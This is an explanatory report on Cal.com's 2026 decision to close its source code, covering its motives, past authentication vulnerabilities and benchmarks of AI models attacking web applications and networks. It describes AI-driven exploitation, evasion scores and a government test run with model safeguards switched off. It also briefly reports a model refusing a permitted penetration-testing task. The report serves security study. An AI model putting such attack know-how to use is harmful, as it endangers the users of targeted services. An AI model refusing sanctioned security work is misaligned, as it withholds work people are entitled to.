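Open-source projects can also use AI to handle some of the extra work. In his conversation with Pumfleet, which apenwarr transcribed, Pennarun suggested having AI review each code change an outsider submits and send back its criticisms. The contributor could then revise the change several times before a maintainer looked at it, and the maintainer would only need to decide whether the project wanted it. He acknowledged that few projects had set this up consistently. According to Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026), the Linux Foundation's Open Source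 Security Foundation announced a guide in November to finding and fixing vulnerabilities with AI, including how to run the AI in isolation and check its results.

### Who promised to stay open, and why

Saffron promised that Discourse would keep its code public under version 2 of the GPL, its licence from the start. He said that 13 years of working in the open had produced no evidence that public code made Discourse less secure, and that hundreds of outside developers had contributed security fixes. But most of those years came before AI could search code well, so they provide little evidence about the new risk.

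The makers of Thunderbird, an open-source email program, said their scheduling tool, Thunderbird Appointment, "will always be open source" and offered to help people replace Cal.com. They were promoting a competing product and gave no security argument.

Corbridge's company had always planned to publish the code of its first product, but Cal.com's decision made it reconsider. It was weighing whether to publish everything, scan everything with AI before release, or publish a smaller version and keep the parts that handle customer data private, which is roughly what Cal.com did. Corbridge remained partly undecided because he had learned the value of open code in his earlier security work, where he sometimes had to read every line of a tool before using it on a client's systems.

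In *The value of open source*, Bleasel (2026) puts this kind of trust first among five things he thinks make open-source products valuable, and the ability to fix the software yourself second. But reading a public repository can't prove what code a hosted service is running, and Cal.com's production code had already diverged from the public version. People who ran their own copy could be more confident, because they could inspect the code they installed.

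Saffron also thought that companies like his and Cal.com owed something to the open-source projects they were built on. Discourse reports flaws it finds in those projects and contributes fixes. Cal.com had said that closing its code "is not a rejection of what open source gave us", but Saffron replied that a company can't take five years of contributions, close the gate and claim to be grateful. Cal.com can still fix flaws in other people's projects, and it left the contributors a version of their work in Cal.diy. But they lost access to the improvements Cal.com makes from now on.

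## The case that the motive was commercial

The most common reaction to the announcement on Hacker News and Slashdot was that AI gave Cal.com a respectable excuse for a business decision. One Slashdot commenter called the security argument a "fig leaf" for leaving open source now that the product was profitable. Another said companies usually make moves like this after their business model collapses. The two disagreed about Cal.com's finances, and neither gave figures.

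Saffron's reply for Discourse was more careful. He didn't think Cal.com was acting in bad faith, but he called security "a convenient frame" for decisions that were really about competitors, investors and a demanding community. He said he didn't judge anyone for feeling those pressures, and objected only to presenting a business decision as a security necessity. He could be right even if nobody at Cal.com lied, because a founder can honestly fear attackers and also find that fear convenient. But Saffron was drawing on his experience of running an open-source company, and cited nothing that had happened inside Cal.com.

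### What Cal.com could gain

Saffron gives the example of a well-funded rival that copies the public code and sells a hosted version at half the price. The AGPL already allowed this for the core features, and the move to the MIT licence made it easier, because a rival no longer has to share its changes. A company that mainly feared cheap copies of its core product would be unlikely to have loosened the licence. Cal.com might still have wanted to protect its paid features and recent rewrites, which it kept private.

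Some Hacker News commenters suspected that Cal.com had a different fear about AI, which was that someone could have a model rewrite the code, perhaps in another programming language, and sell the result without following the licence. Copyright protects the code, not the idea of a booking page, so anyone may write a new program that does the same things. The traditional safe method is for one team to study the original and describe what it does, and for a second team, which never sees the original, to write new code from that description. If the same model reads the source code and writes the new version, there is no such separation, so a court might treat its output as a copy. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and keeping the code private makes such a rewrite much harder.

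A commercial motive would explain why Cal.com hid its code instead of just choosing a stricter licence. However, the older code is still public, and a rival could also copy the features by using the product. One Hacker News commenter argued that Cal.com's real protection is that customers don't want to switch. Richelsen told investors much the same in *Series A Memo* in January 2022, reporting only a handful of account deletion requests among 10,000 users.

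The memo also supports the theory that Cal.com wanted more of its users to pay. Richelsen wrote that converting people who used the free plan or ran their own copies would be harder than finding new customers. He calculated that at $12 a month, the company needed 7,000 paying users to earn $1 million a year. Trend Reader (2026) considered the closure almost inevitable because self-hosters are enthusiastic but don't pay for the hosted service.

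Months before it closed the code, Cal.com was already pushing self-hosters to pay. In June 2025, a reviewer for the site *is it really FOSS?* found that Cal.com, in its README, told anyone copying the code into a private repository to buy a commercial licence, although the AGPL allows private copies. The open code also seemed to depend on the commercial code, so it didn't work on its own as supplied.

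Sacra's *Cal.com adopts restrictive licensing model* makes a similar argument about larger users, such as marketplaces and telehealth companies, which could handle huge numbers of bookings with the public code and pay nothing, but it doesn't name any that did. But closing the code also puts some sales at risk. Sacra's *Cal.com alienating its developer community* describes engineers who tried self-hosting the public version and later got their employers to buy features such as single sign-on.

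Investors had reasons to want faster growth. In April 2022 they valued Cal.com at $150 million, more than 800 times its annual revenue, which Latka's *Cal.com revenue, valuation & funding* puts at $180,000 for the following month. But they probably could not have forced the founders to close the code because, according to Sacra, the founders still held about 75% of the company after the first two funding rounds. OSS Capital, which led the first round, also specialises in open-source companies.

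Saffron's remaining explanation is that closing the code ends arguments with users, who complain publicly about decisions they dislike and sometimes start rival versions. Cal.com did have such arguments. The reviewer at *is it really FOSS?* wrote that people had raised problems with its licences several times and that the company had deflected them. But avoiding them seems a small gain compared with losing outside contributors, and people can still complain on Cal.diy's public repository.

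### Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis

Sacra compares Cal.com with three companies whose software other developers build on. Elastic makes the search engine Elasticsearch, and Redis makes a fast database. HashiCorp makes Terraform, which sets up cloud servers. All three complained that other companies were making money from their software without giving enough back. After each company changed its license, outsiders started a fork, a separate version built from a copy of its code.

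| Company | Change of licence | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elastic, January 2021 | From the permissive Apache licence to two licences that restrict selling the software as a service | Amazon started the fork OpenSearch; Elastic added the AGPL as an option in 2024 |
| HashiCorp, August 2023 | From the Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License, which bars competing products | Other companies started the fork OpenTofu; IBM bought HashiCorp in 2025 with the new licence still in place |
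| Redis, March 2024 | From the permissive BSD licence to two licences that restrict competing services | Cloud companies backed the fork Valkey; Redis added the AGPL as an option in 2025 |

All three companies kept their code readable. A company can sue a competitor that breaks its licence, but attackers ignore licences, so the only way to keep them from reading the code is to hide it. Cal.com's decision to hide its production code therefore fits the security explanation better than the commercial ones, apart from the fear of AI rewrites.

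Elastic and Redis returned to open source with the AGPL, the licence that Cal.com gave up. They had restricted their code because of particular competitors, and the restrictions mattered less once those competitors had their own forks. Cal.com's stated reason is a general threat from AI, which has no such obvious end.

### The claim of 300% growth

A Hacker News commenter writing as "we" for Cal.com denied the accusation. The commenter said the company had run an "extremely profitable" business for five years, had grown 300% a year while its code was open, and was hurt more than helped by closing the code. Pumfleet also denied a commercial motive, telling ZDNet in a passage reprinted on Slashdot that the decision was "entirely around the vulnerability that open source introduces". But he didn't repeat the financial claims in his announcement or in the two Web Summit sessions that apenwarr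 transcribed.

Revenue figures from two sources allow a rough check. Latka, a site that interviews software founders, got its figures from Pumfleet, while Sacra estimated annual recurring revenue from outside the company.

| Date | Latka | Sacra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2022 | $180,000 | |
| August 2023 | $1.6 million | |
| October 2024 | $5.1 million | |
| End of 2024 | | $2.9 million |
| End of 2025 | | $6.2 million |
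| July 2026 | | $10 million |

Latka's revenue figures grow about 28-fold between May 2022 and October 2024, or almost exactly 300% a year, so the claim was probably true for that period if Pumfleet gave Latka the right numbers. Growth then slowed to about 114% in 2025, according to Sacra's estimates. Comparing Latka's figure for October 2024 with Sacra's for the end of 2025 gives a rise of only about a fifth in 14 months, but the two sources disagree too much about 2024 for that comparison to be reliable. Sacra also gives another figure for 2024, $4.6 million, elsewhere on the same page. No combination of these figures gives 300% growth for 2025.

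The claim of five profitable years is almost certainly false. In May 2022 Cal.com had 20 employees and took in about $15,000 a month, which could not have covered their salaries. Sacra says the company was only approaching its first profitable month in mid-2023. It may well have made money since then, because it has few sales staff and the founders long paid themselves only $70,000 a year. Cal.com could settle this by publishing its accounts. It used to say, on its page *The most public private company*, that it shared its salaries and core metrics.

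It is more believable that Cal.com lost some business by closing its code. Openness was a large part of its appeal, and Richelsen told investors in the memo that the company could achieve its vision only by being the most open product available. One Hacker News commenter said that both of their companies would cancel their subscriptions. Sacra's estimates don't show a large loss, however. Sacra estimated growth of 61% between the end of 2025 and July 2026, a slightly faster monthly rate than in 2025. That period includes only three months after the announcement, and large customers on annual contracts may not have been able to leave yet. Even a loss wouldn't rule out a commercial motive, because a company might accept it in the hope of earning more from enterprises later.

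### What contributors had agreed to

Cal.com probably had permission to use outsiders' contributions in a closed product, since its README mentions a contributor licence agreement. Williams's explanation of the change from the AGPL to MIT doesn't mention asking contributors for permission, which makes sense if they had already agreed. But neither source gives the agreement's terms or confirms that every contributor signed it.

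Contributors usually give up less under contributor license agreements than people assume. The lawyer kemitchell (2023) points out in *Real and Imagined CLA Overreach* that they still own what they wrote and can reuse it or license it to someone else.

Many people objected that the arrangement was unfair, whether or not it was legal. A Slashdot commenter argued that combining the AGPL with a contributor agreement defeats the licence's purpose, because the company can still take everyone's work private. That work ranged from small bug fixes to "huge features", according to an earlier post by Pumfleet about building an open-source company. A participant on Discourse's forum said that Cal.com had thrown away the trust it had built, and asked why anyone would now help with its version for hobbyists.

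One Hacker News commenter suggested that projects accept contributions without any such agreement, so that no company can change the licence on its own. This would have made it much harder for Cal.com to close its AGPL code. It wouldn't protect contributors to Cal.diy, because the MIT licence lets anyone, including Cal.com and its rivals, use their work in a closed product.

### Telling the explanations apart

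Another Hacker News commenter thought Cal.com must have already wanted to close its code, because too little time had passed since the Mythos announcement for a company to abandon a core principle. The plan almost certainly predated that announcement, given the private rewrites. But Cal.com never gave Mythos as its reason, and according to Claw Times, Pumfleet told ZDNet, "We saw this coming anyway". Cal.com also had recent reasons to worry, including serious vulnerabilities that became public in January 2026 and its work with Strix in the weeks before the announcement.

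Knowing when Cal.com started the private version, and what its staff wrote about it at the time, would help show the motive. Security is less likely to have been the original reason if Cal.com started preparing to close its code long before January 2026, when security reports to Metabase surged, and much more likely if it started soon after the January vulnerabilities.

Other evidence fits both explanations. Removing the enterprise features from the public code protects revenue and gives attackers less to read, as does letting only paying self-hosters into the private repository. Pumfleet has consistently given the same reason, but he would probably do so even if it weren't the real one. In a Web Summit session transcribed by apenwarr, the moderator asked whether worried customers had prompted the change. Pumfleet talked about AI's inconsistent answers and didn't mention any customer asking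 for it.

The two motives also overlap, because Pumfleet's complaint about having to act as a cybersecurity company was partly about cost. Most likely, Cal.com was genuinely worried about security, and closing the code also suited its business, which increasingly depended on enterprise customers. The available evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more, or whether the company would have closed its code without the AI threat.

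In April, a Hacker News commenter asked Cal.com how it would measure whether the threat had eased enough to reopen the code. Cal.com could, for example, promise to reopen it if outside testers with the source code found few serious flaws that testers without it had missed. If that condition were met and Cal.com still kept the code closed, the commercial explanation would become much more convincing.

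## Security flaws found in Cal.com before and after the announcement

In the months before it closed its code, Cal.com fixed several flaws that would have let strangers into customers' accounts. Pumfleet didn't mention them in the announcement, although they support his argument better than the BSD example does. Sharma was one of the few critics who mentioned any of them.

### The mistakes

Cal.com disclosed one of these flaws on 3 December 2025 as CVE-2025-66489, its number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Two-factor login requires a password and then a short-lived code from the user's phone. Because of a logic error, Cal.com's server skipped the password check when a login attempt included a code. BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication flaw reported in Cal.com* explains that people who used two-factor login still had some protection because the server checked their code.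 Most users hadn't turned it on, and an attacker could get into their accounts without a password or a valid code. GCVE, a public vulnerability database, lists the flaw's severity as 9.9 out of 10.

CVE-2026-23478 followed on 13 January 2026 and received the maximum severity score of 10. When someone logs in, the server issues a session token, a piece of data that identifies them in later requests. Cal.com's server let users change the email address in their own token without checking that the new address was theirs. Anyone who knew a customer's email address could therefore act as that customer. Two-factor login didn't prevent this because the change happened after the server had finished checking the login.

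According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-23478* (2026), the flaw affected every version from 3.1.6 until it was fixed in 6.0.7. A July 2023 entry in the same database covers versions up to 3.1.4 and mentions no later release with a fix. Version 3.1.6 therefore probably came out around then or soon after, so the flaw would have been in public code for more than two years.

*Cal.com Access Control Flaws Expose Millions of Bookings* (Underhill, 2026) describes two more flaws, which the start-up Gecko Security published later in January. When someone signed up as a member of an organisation, Cal.com did not properly check whether their email address already belonged to a user elsewhere on the service. An attacker could use this to replace that user's password and take over the account, including its calendar connections, without the victim being warned. Cal.com also failed to check permissions on some requests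 for bookings, so any logged-in user could read or delete other customers' bookings. These included attendees' names and email addresses, which could reveal that someone was seeing a particular doctor or lawyer.

In all of these cases, Cal.com failed to check who a user was or what that user was allowed to do. Such mistakes are common, so the flaws, though serious, don't show that Cal.com's code was unusually bad. Ahmad writes that Hex Security's AI agents found about 2,000 vulnerabilities at 28 companies. The most common type, with 177 cases, let attackers reach other users' data by changing an identifier. Another 105 cases involved sensitive functions that didn't require a login.

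### Who found them, and how

Strix also reported flaws to Cal.com in the weeks before the announcement, but withheld the details because some flaws were still unfixed on 15 April.

| Flaw | Finder | AI used? | Finder read the source code? | Fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skipped password check | Not public | Unknown | Unknown | By 3 December 2025, in version 5.9.8 |
| Takeover through the session token | "jaydns", through Veria Labs | Probably | Probably | By 13 January 2026, in version 6.0.7 |
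| Takeover at sign-up, and exposed bookings | Gecko Security | Yes | Almost certainly | By 29 January 2026, in version 6.0.8 |
| Undisclosed flaws | Strix | Yes | Probably | Some still open on 15 April 2026 |

HEAL Security's *Critical Cal.com Vulnerability Let Attackers Bypass Authentication and Hijack any User Account*, a repost of a Cyber Security News article, credits the discovery of the session-token flaw to a researcher called jaydns and a company called "Veri-Labs". The company is almost certainly Veria Labs, a start-up that has a founder named Jayden and uses AI agents to search customers' code for flaws and then try to exploit them. CybersecTools, a directory of security products, lists Cal.com among the products in which Veria Labs has found vulnerabilities. But the founders belong to a leading American competitive hacking team, so one of them may have found this flaw by hand.

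There is clearer evidence that Gecko used AI to read the source code. Underhill presents Gecko's findings as an example of AI-assisted analysis, and Gecko Security sells a source code scanner that it invited people to try on any open-source repository. Gecko also used Cal.com to book product demonstrations through its launch page. Strix's agents probably read the code too, since Cal.com said Strix had been scanning it.

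Another AI security start-up, winfunc, lists "Cal" among the products in which its agent has found flaws, according to Y Combinator's *winfunc*. At least three, and probably four, companies selling AI security tools had therefore found flaws in Cal.com. This fits Al-Sakran's account of start-ups that scan public code to advertise themselves.

It isn't clear how long any of the fixes took, because the public dates show when Cal.com disclosed a flaw, not when it learned of it. HEAL Security reports that the company patched its hosted service immediately after learning of the session-token flaw. Strix called the engineering team "incredibly responsive" even in an article criticising Cal.com's decision.

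### Whether anyone used the flaws

CyberDudeBivash (2026), in *CVSS 10.0 Alert*, claimed on 16 January that criminals were already using the session-token flaw, that Cal.com had confirmed it, and that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The post gives no evidence for these claims. It guesses at which part of the program was at fault, later calls the flaw an SQL injection (a different kind of mistake), and promotes the author's own security products.

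The blog's claim is almost certainly false. CISA's published assessment of the flaw, which GCVE reproduces, gives its exploitation status as "none", but CISA made that assessment two days before the blog post, so it isn't conclusive on its own. The US government's vulnerability database normally displays a notice when a flaw is in CISA's catalogue, and its page for this one, NVD's *CVE-2026-23478 Detail* (2026), had no such notice in February. A separate tracker, vuln.today's *CVE-2026-23478 vulnerability details*, also shows the flaw as absent from the catalogue. According to HEAL Security, Cal.com's maintainers had seen no sign of attacks either.

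In CISA's assessment, "none" also means that no exploit is publicly available, but Vulners' *CVE-2026-23478* lists one that appeared on GitHub on 15 January, the day after the assessment. From then on, attacking a self-hosted copy that still had the flaw took much less skill. Cal.com could search its own service's logs for signs of an attack, but nobody could do that for every self-hosted copy. The risk now appears low. GCVE's record includes an automated estimate from October 2026 that puts the chance of attackers using the flaw in the following 30 days at about 0.5%.

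Sharma wrote that Gecko's findings involved "millions of leaked bookings". The flaws gave unauthorized people access to bookings, but Underhill reports no public evidence that anyone exploited them. Sharma was also wrong to say that Cal.com's fixes for these flaws are closed. They came out in version 6.0.8 in January, when the code was still public.

### What the flaws suggest about public code

Pumfleet could have used these flaws to make his case. A mistake that gave access to any account was in public code for years, and the project's hundreds of contributors apparently missed it. Sharma similarly notes that Gecko, an AI company, found its flaws before anyone in the community did. Once AI scanners were good enough, several companies found serious flaws in Cal.com within a few months, and attackers could have run similar scans. Cal.com's private rewrites may have been partly a response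 to the flaws, since they covered roughly the same areas.

Critics of the decision can point to the same events. Every publicly named finder was an outsider who reported the problem to Cal.com, and there is no public evidence that any customer lost data. Gecko's scanner reads source code, so if the repository had been private, Gecko might never have found those flaws, leaving them in the product until someone else did. A commenter on Hacker News argued that attackers gain more from public code than "good samaritan defenders" do, but the known finders had a commercial reason to help.

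The public record doesn't show which reading is right, because it would look much the same if no attackers had found the flaws as if a few had found them and used them carefully.

### Since April 2026

No breach of Cal.com has become public since it closed its code, and as of October, GCVE's list for the company had no new flaws in the commercial product. This is only weak evidence that the product has become safer, because outsiders learn of far fewer flaws in a closed hosted service. CVEs are published mainly so that people who run a program know to update it. When Cal.com fixes its own servers, customers of the hosted service don't have to do anything, so the company has little reason to publish an entry, and it can warn its remaining self-hosting customers privately. Outsiders can also no longer read the fixes in the code.

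The list was incomplete even while the code was public. It has only four entries for Cal.com, two of them from 2023, and none covers the flaws that Gecko found or those that Strix reported.

Cal.com pays an outside firm to try to break into its web application once a year and then confirm that the company has fixed what the firm found, according to *Security at Cal.com*, the company's security page as it stood in November 2026. The company also holds an ISO 27001 certificate, which covers how it manages security, and a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an auditor checks whether its controls worked over a period of time. None of these is a public audit of the closed code. If Cal.com was already having yearly tests between 2023 and 2025, they missed the session-token flaw. Cal.com has not published the number and severity of the flaws that each test finds, which would let outsiders see, without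 access to the code, whether the product was improving. It has also not announced any step back towards open source.

Cal.com has changed how outsiders report flaws. In April, its *Security* page directed them to the project's advisory page on GitHub. By November, it directed them to a form run by Bugcrowd, a company that handles vulnerability reports for other businesses, and authorised testing only on a separate copy of the service. The page offers to credit finders but doesn't mention payment, although comments on the company's behalf in April had listed bug bounties among its defences.

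Both versions of the page forbid automated scanners on Cal.com's systems. Under the November version, anyone who wants to use one must ask for a sandbox, an isolated copy for testing. When the code was public, well-meaning researchers could run AI scanners on it without asking anyone. They now need Cal.com's permission, though attackers can ignore the rules.

The November page also excludes cross-site scripting, which was not among the April exclusions. This type of flaw lets an attacker plant code on a web page that then runs in other visitors' browsers. It matters for Cal.com because customers send strangers links to their booking pages. In August, a critical cross-site scripting flaw in Cal.diy became public. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57858* (2026) lists it as affecting versions as old as 2.1.1, which came out years before the split, so Cal.com's commercial service probably had the same flaw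 at some point. Outsiders can't read the production code to check whether the flaw is still there, and Cal.com's published terms would let the company reject a report about it as out of scope.

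## How much hiding the code slows an AI attacker

Attackers can no longer read the source code that runs on Cal.com's servers, but they can still send requests to those servers, as can anyone who books a meeting through Cal.com. Pumfleet and his critics disagree about how much losing access to the code matters.

### What disappeared and what stayed visible

| What an attacker may want to know | After Cal.com closed the code |
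| --- | --- |
| What the browser program does | Visible to anyone who opens a page |
| Which requests the server accepts | Largely visible in the browser program and its traffic |
| How the server answers a request | Visible to anyone who sends one |
| Which permissions the server checks | Hidden, so outsiders have to infer it from the answers |
| How the server stores and handles data | Mostly hidden |

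Because individuals can use Cal.com for free, an attacker can also open an account and see what a logged-in customer sees, which is enough to notice some mistakes. One of the flaws that Gecko Security reported let any logged-in user read other people's bookings, and the server's responses would have revealed it. The password flaw from December 2025 was less obvious from outside because it appeared only when a login attempt included a two-factor code, so an outsider had to try that and notice the result.

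An attacker can also download a public repository and have an AI search it for weeks without leaving a trace on Cal.com's systems. But testing the live service means sending requests, which Cal.com can record, slow down or block.

### Hosted services and shipped programs

Several Slashdot commenters and other critics objected that AI can read machine code too. The objection doesn't apply to Cal.com's server program, which outsiders never receive. One of the critics pointed out that the company also has phone and desktop apps, but these reveal about as much as the browser program does, and the permission checks stay on the server.

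For software that customers install, the critics have a strong case. In Anthropic's tests on closed-source programs, Mythos Preview found ways to crash servers remotely, take full control of smartphones through their built-in software, and gain higher privileges on desktop operating systems. The researchers worked offline, on copies of the programs.

The evidence relevant to Cal.com comes from tests in which an AI attacked a running web application, ideally once with the source code and once without.

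### Ahmad's two figures

Cal.com's only number on this question comes from Huzaifa Ahmad of Hex Security, who says in the passage that Slashdot reprinted from ZDNet that open-source applications are "5-10x easier to exploit than closed-source ones". He doesn't say whether "easier" means that attacks take less time, cost less, require less skill or succeed more often. He also doesn't say which applications he compared. If they were different products, the open ones might have been easier to exploit because they were older or had smaller security teams.

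In his guest post on Cal.com's blog, Ahmad doesn't repeat the figure. He writes instead that access to source code increased vulnerability detection by about 20% in a controlled test. This claim is clearer because the applications were the same and only the access differed. The test used a public set of practice targets from XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration testing. According to *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), the set contains 104 small web applications covering 26 types of flaw. Each has a hidden piece of text that an attacker can reach only by exploiting the flaw, so it is easy to tell whether an attempt succeeded.

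It is tempting to conclude that the true advantage is 20% and that the earlier figure exaggerated it enormously. However, the two numbers may measure different things, and even the same test result can look large or small depending on how one expresses it. Here are two invented results, each with 20% more detections:

| Found without code | Found with code | Missed without code | Missed with code |
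| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 50 | 40 |
| 80 of 100 | 96 of 100 | 20 | 4 |

In the second row, the AI misses five times as many flaws when it can't see the code. That gap could accurately be called a 20% difference or a fivefold one. Nothing suggests that Ahmad got his "5-10x" this way, but he doesn't give the starting rate, so readers can't rule it out. He also doesn't say which model he used, how many times he ran the test, or whether "20%" means a fifth more detections or 20 percentage points.

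Neither kind of success rate measures how much effort an attack takes. An AI might find the same flaw with and without the code but need ten times as many requests without it. That would matter to Cal.com, because an attacker who sends more requests spends more and is easier to notice.

The practice targets are also a poor stand-in for a large commercial service. *Baselines Before Architecture* describes the set as a standard benchmark that can't replace real penetration testing, where defences may adapt and an attacker has to work out what is worth attacking. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (2026), which used 30 of the same targets, the AI started with only each site's address, but it could still assume that the site contained a flaw. Source code might help more on a product as large as Cal.com, because there is much more to search, or it might help less if a model can't keep track of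 so much code.

Ahmad's other data come from the 28 companies where Hex Security's agents found about 2,000 flaws. The agents tested production systems over 90 days, produced a working demonstration of every flaw, and rated 829 critical or high in severity. The median scan found 15 flaws, and 65.1% of scans found at least one critical flaw. His averages imply about 86 scans, or three per company, but he doesn't say whether a flaw that appeared in several scans counts more than once.

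These results show that AI can find serious flaws in working commercial systems. They would be strong evidence against Cal.com's decision if most of the systems were closed source and the agents had attacked them without the code, but Ahmad doesn't say whether either was true. He writes that he sees the advantage of source access "in real-world scenarios, too", but gives no numbers.

Ahmad sells automated security testing, so he benefits if readers think AI attacks are a serious threat. But he warns that closed code isn't safe by default, because a determined attacker with enough computing power can eventually find a way in without seeing the code. His warning fits the claim that hiding code slows attackers, but is hard to reconcile with the idea that it stops them.

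### Tests on real web applications

XBOW has published more informative results, from a private benchmark that it built from real open-source web applications. It puts an old version with a known vulnerability on a test server and has an AI attack it. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) describes how Mythos Preview performed. The AI had 80 actions, such as writing and running a short program, to find the flaw and prove that it could exploit it.

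XBOW tested the model with access to the live site, the source code, or both, and the model did best with both. Taking away the live site hurt its performance more than taking away the code, even though every flaw in the benchmark was visible in the code. One reason is that the model needed the live site to confirm flaws it suspected from reading the code.

That result doesn't measure the effect of closing a repository, though critics of Cal.com could quote it. An attacker who used to have both the live site and the code now has only the site, so the relevant comparison is between those two conditions. Performance was lower without the code, but Ziegler's post describes the results without giving a figure for the drop.

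It does compare Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model when the testing began. Mythos missed 42% fewer flaws without the source code and 55% fewer with it. The ratio of flaws missed without the code to flaws missed with it was therefore about 29% higher for Mythos, so whatever advantage the code gave Opus 4.6, it gave Mythos a larger one in relative terms. If later models continue to improve faster at reading code than at attacking sites without it, hiding the code will remove a growing share of what they can do.

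The models are also quickly getting better at attacking sites. Ziegler reported in *GPT-5.5* (2026) that, on the same kind of benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the flaws, Opus 4.6 missed 18% and GPT-5.5 missed 10%. With the source code, GPT-5.5 did so well that Ziegler considered the benchmark no longer a useful test. Even without the code, it did better than GPT-5 had done with it. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so eight months of progress helped an attacker more than having the code did.

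Within eight months, an attacker without the code could do at least as much on these applications as one with the code could do before, which gives a rough idea of the delay. A company benefits from such a delay mainly if it uses the time to find and fix its own flaws rather than assuming the danger has passed.

XBOW sells tests of live sites, and Ziegler acknowledges that the importance of live access is the company's selling point. The benchmark's other weakness probably matters more: all of its applications are open source, so the models may have learned some of their code in training and may use what they learned even when attacking a site "without the code". Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* explains that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source projects, and are likely to do worst on specialised software outside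 it. XBOW's results without source code may therefore overstate how well an AI would do against an application whose code was never public.

### Tests on applications the models had not seen

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower figures. The researchers work for a company that sells specialised security models. For their test they introduced five web applications, including a shop, a bank and a project-management tool, with 118 known flaws in total. The attacking AI had ordinary user accounts but no source code, much like someone who signs up for Cal.com.

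General-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, found only 4% to 8% of the flaws when the researchers just gave them the site's address and asked them to test it. Adding a browser and a professional testing tool raised this to 10% to 19%. The company's own agents, which follow a set procedure for each type of flaw, found more than half of the flaws within a given type. GPT-5.4 did badly partly because it sometimes refused the task.

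Both companies tested models of about the same generation, so the models can't explain such a large difference between these figures and XBOW's. XBOW's agents use tools and procedures it developed for this work and look for one known flaw at a time, while the general-purpose models in the other test had to find dozens with little guidance. Familiar code may also explain some of the difference. Without source code, an attacker's success probably depends heavily on having a good attack system as well as a good model.

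With source code, an ordinary programming assistant may be enough. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports that the programming assistant Claude Code, running the Chinese model GLM-5.3, succeeded on 84.5% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark. The tasks involve reproducing known vulnerabilities in real code repositories, which is easier than discovering new ones, so the figure isn't comparable with the 4% to 8%. It does suggest that people with little expertise can do a lot with readable code. Pumfleet feared that AI would let almost anyone attack Cal.com, and hiding the code probably hinders those people more than it hinders a skilled team with its own tools.

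Dahiya and colleagues also tested whether models could identify vulnerable source code, but they used a separate collection of short functions in C, Java and Python, so their work can't show how much the code would have helped on the five applications. The general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15% and 46% of the harmless functions. This helps explain why XBOW's model needed the live site, because an attacker with only the code would have many false alarms to sort through.

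Hiding the code seems to hinder attackers most when they are trying to find a flaw. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) tested this step separately from exploitation, using five open-source attack agents and 50 vulnerabilities in realistic web applications. When given accurate information about the flaw, the agents exploited up to 90% of the vulnerabilities. When they had to investigate for themselves, they identified only about half. Source code is less helpful than being told the answer, so it would probably have closed only part of that gap. If these figures are taken at face value, source code could make a substantial difference to these agents, but not a fivefold one.

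Agents that attack from outside also have trouble keeping track of what they have learned. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a review of 111 studies found that agents, between the stages of an attack, lose passwords, login sessions and routes. Having the code wouldn't necessarily fix this. Newer models also tend to overcome this sort of weakness, and most of the studies in such a review tested models that are now old.

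### AI against whole networks

The newest models can do far more without inside information than the ones that worried Cal.com in April. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network and the hardest such test it has built. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that both OpenAI models compromised the network in every completed run without human help. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. The institute hadn't planted a way in, so the models had to find routes that its staff had not intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

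The test favored the models because the institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had planned. The institute was also measuring whether the models could break in, not how much faster they would have been with more information, such as source code. A company network also offers many ways in. An attacker who gets onto one machine can look around, copy programs and use what is stored there, while someone attacking Cal.com from outside has only the public service until a first attack succeeds.

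Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra's test result suggests that an AI doesn't need the target's source code to do serious damage. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

The security company Irregular had already found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws across a range of targets, but not in fully hardened ones. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on tasks in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on evasion, up from 51%. This favours Cal.com, because if AI is improving much faster at breaking in than at staying unnoticed, a company gains something by forcing attackers to search on its live service, where it can see them.

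How much Cal.com gains from closing its code depends on whether it monitors its traffic. Its rules forbid automated scanning, and it could block accounts that behave like scanners. An attacker could respond by working slowly or spreading requests over many accounts, which would at least take longer. None of the web application tests described above measured this, because nobody tried to stop the AI from sending requests, so they leave out what may be the largest practical benefit of closing the code.

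### The copies made before April 2026

The discussion so far assumes that the attacker doesn't have the code, but attackers have much of Cal.com's code because the public repository kept its history. AI models' training data probably includes it too, since Cal.com was the kind of popular open-source project that Schneier on Security describes. An AI attacking Cal.com today may therefore start with a fair amount of information about how the service works, even without being given the old code.

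An old copy of the code is useful to an attacker wherever the production code hasn't changed. The attacker can search it privately for possible flaws, then check only those against the live service. This removes much of the advantage of making attackers search in public view.

If Pumfleet is right that Cal.com had already rewritten its identity checks and data handling by April, the old code is least reliable as a guide to the parts of the production code that interest attackers most. But Cal.com has not said how much of the production code is new, so outsiders can only guess how quickly the old copies are becoming less useful to attackers.

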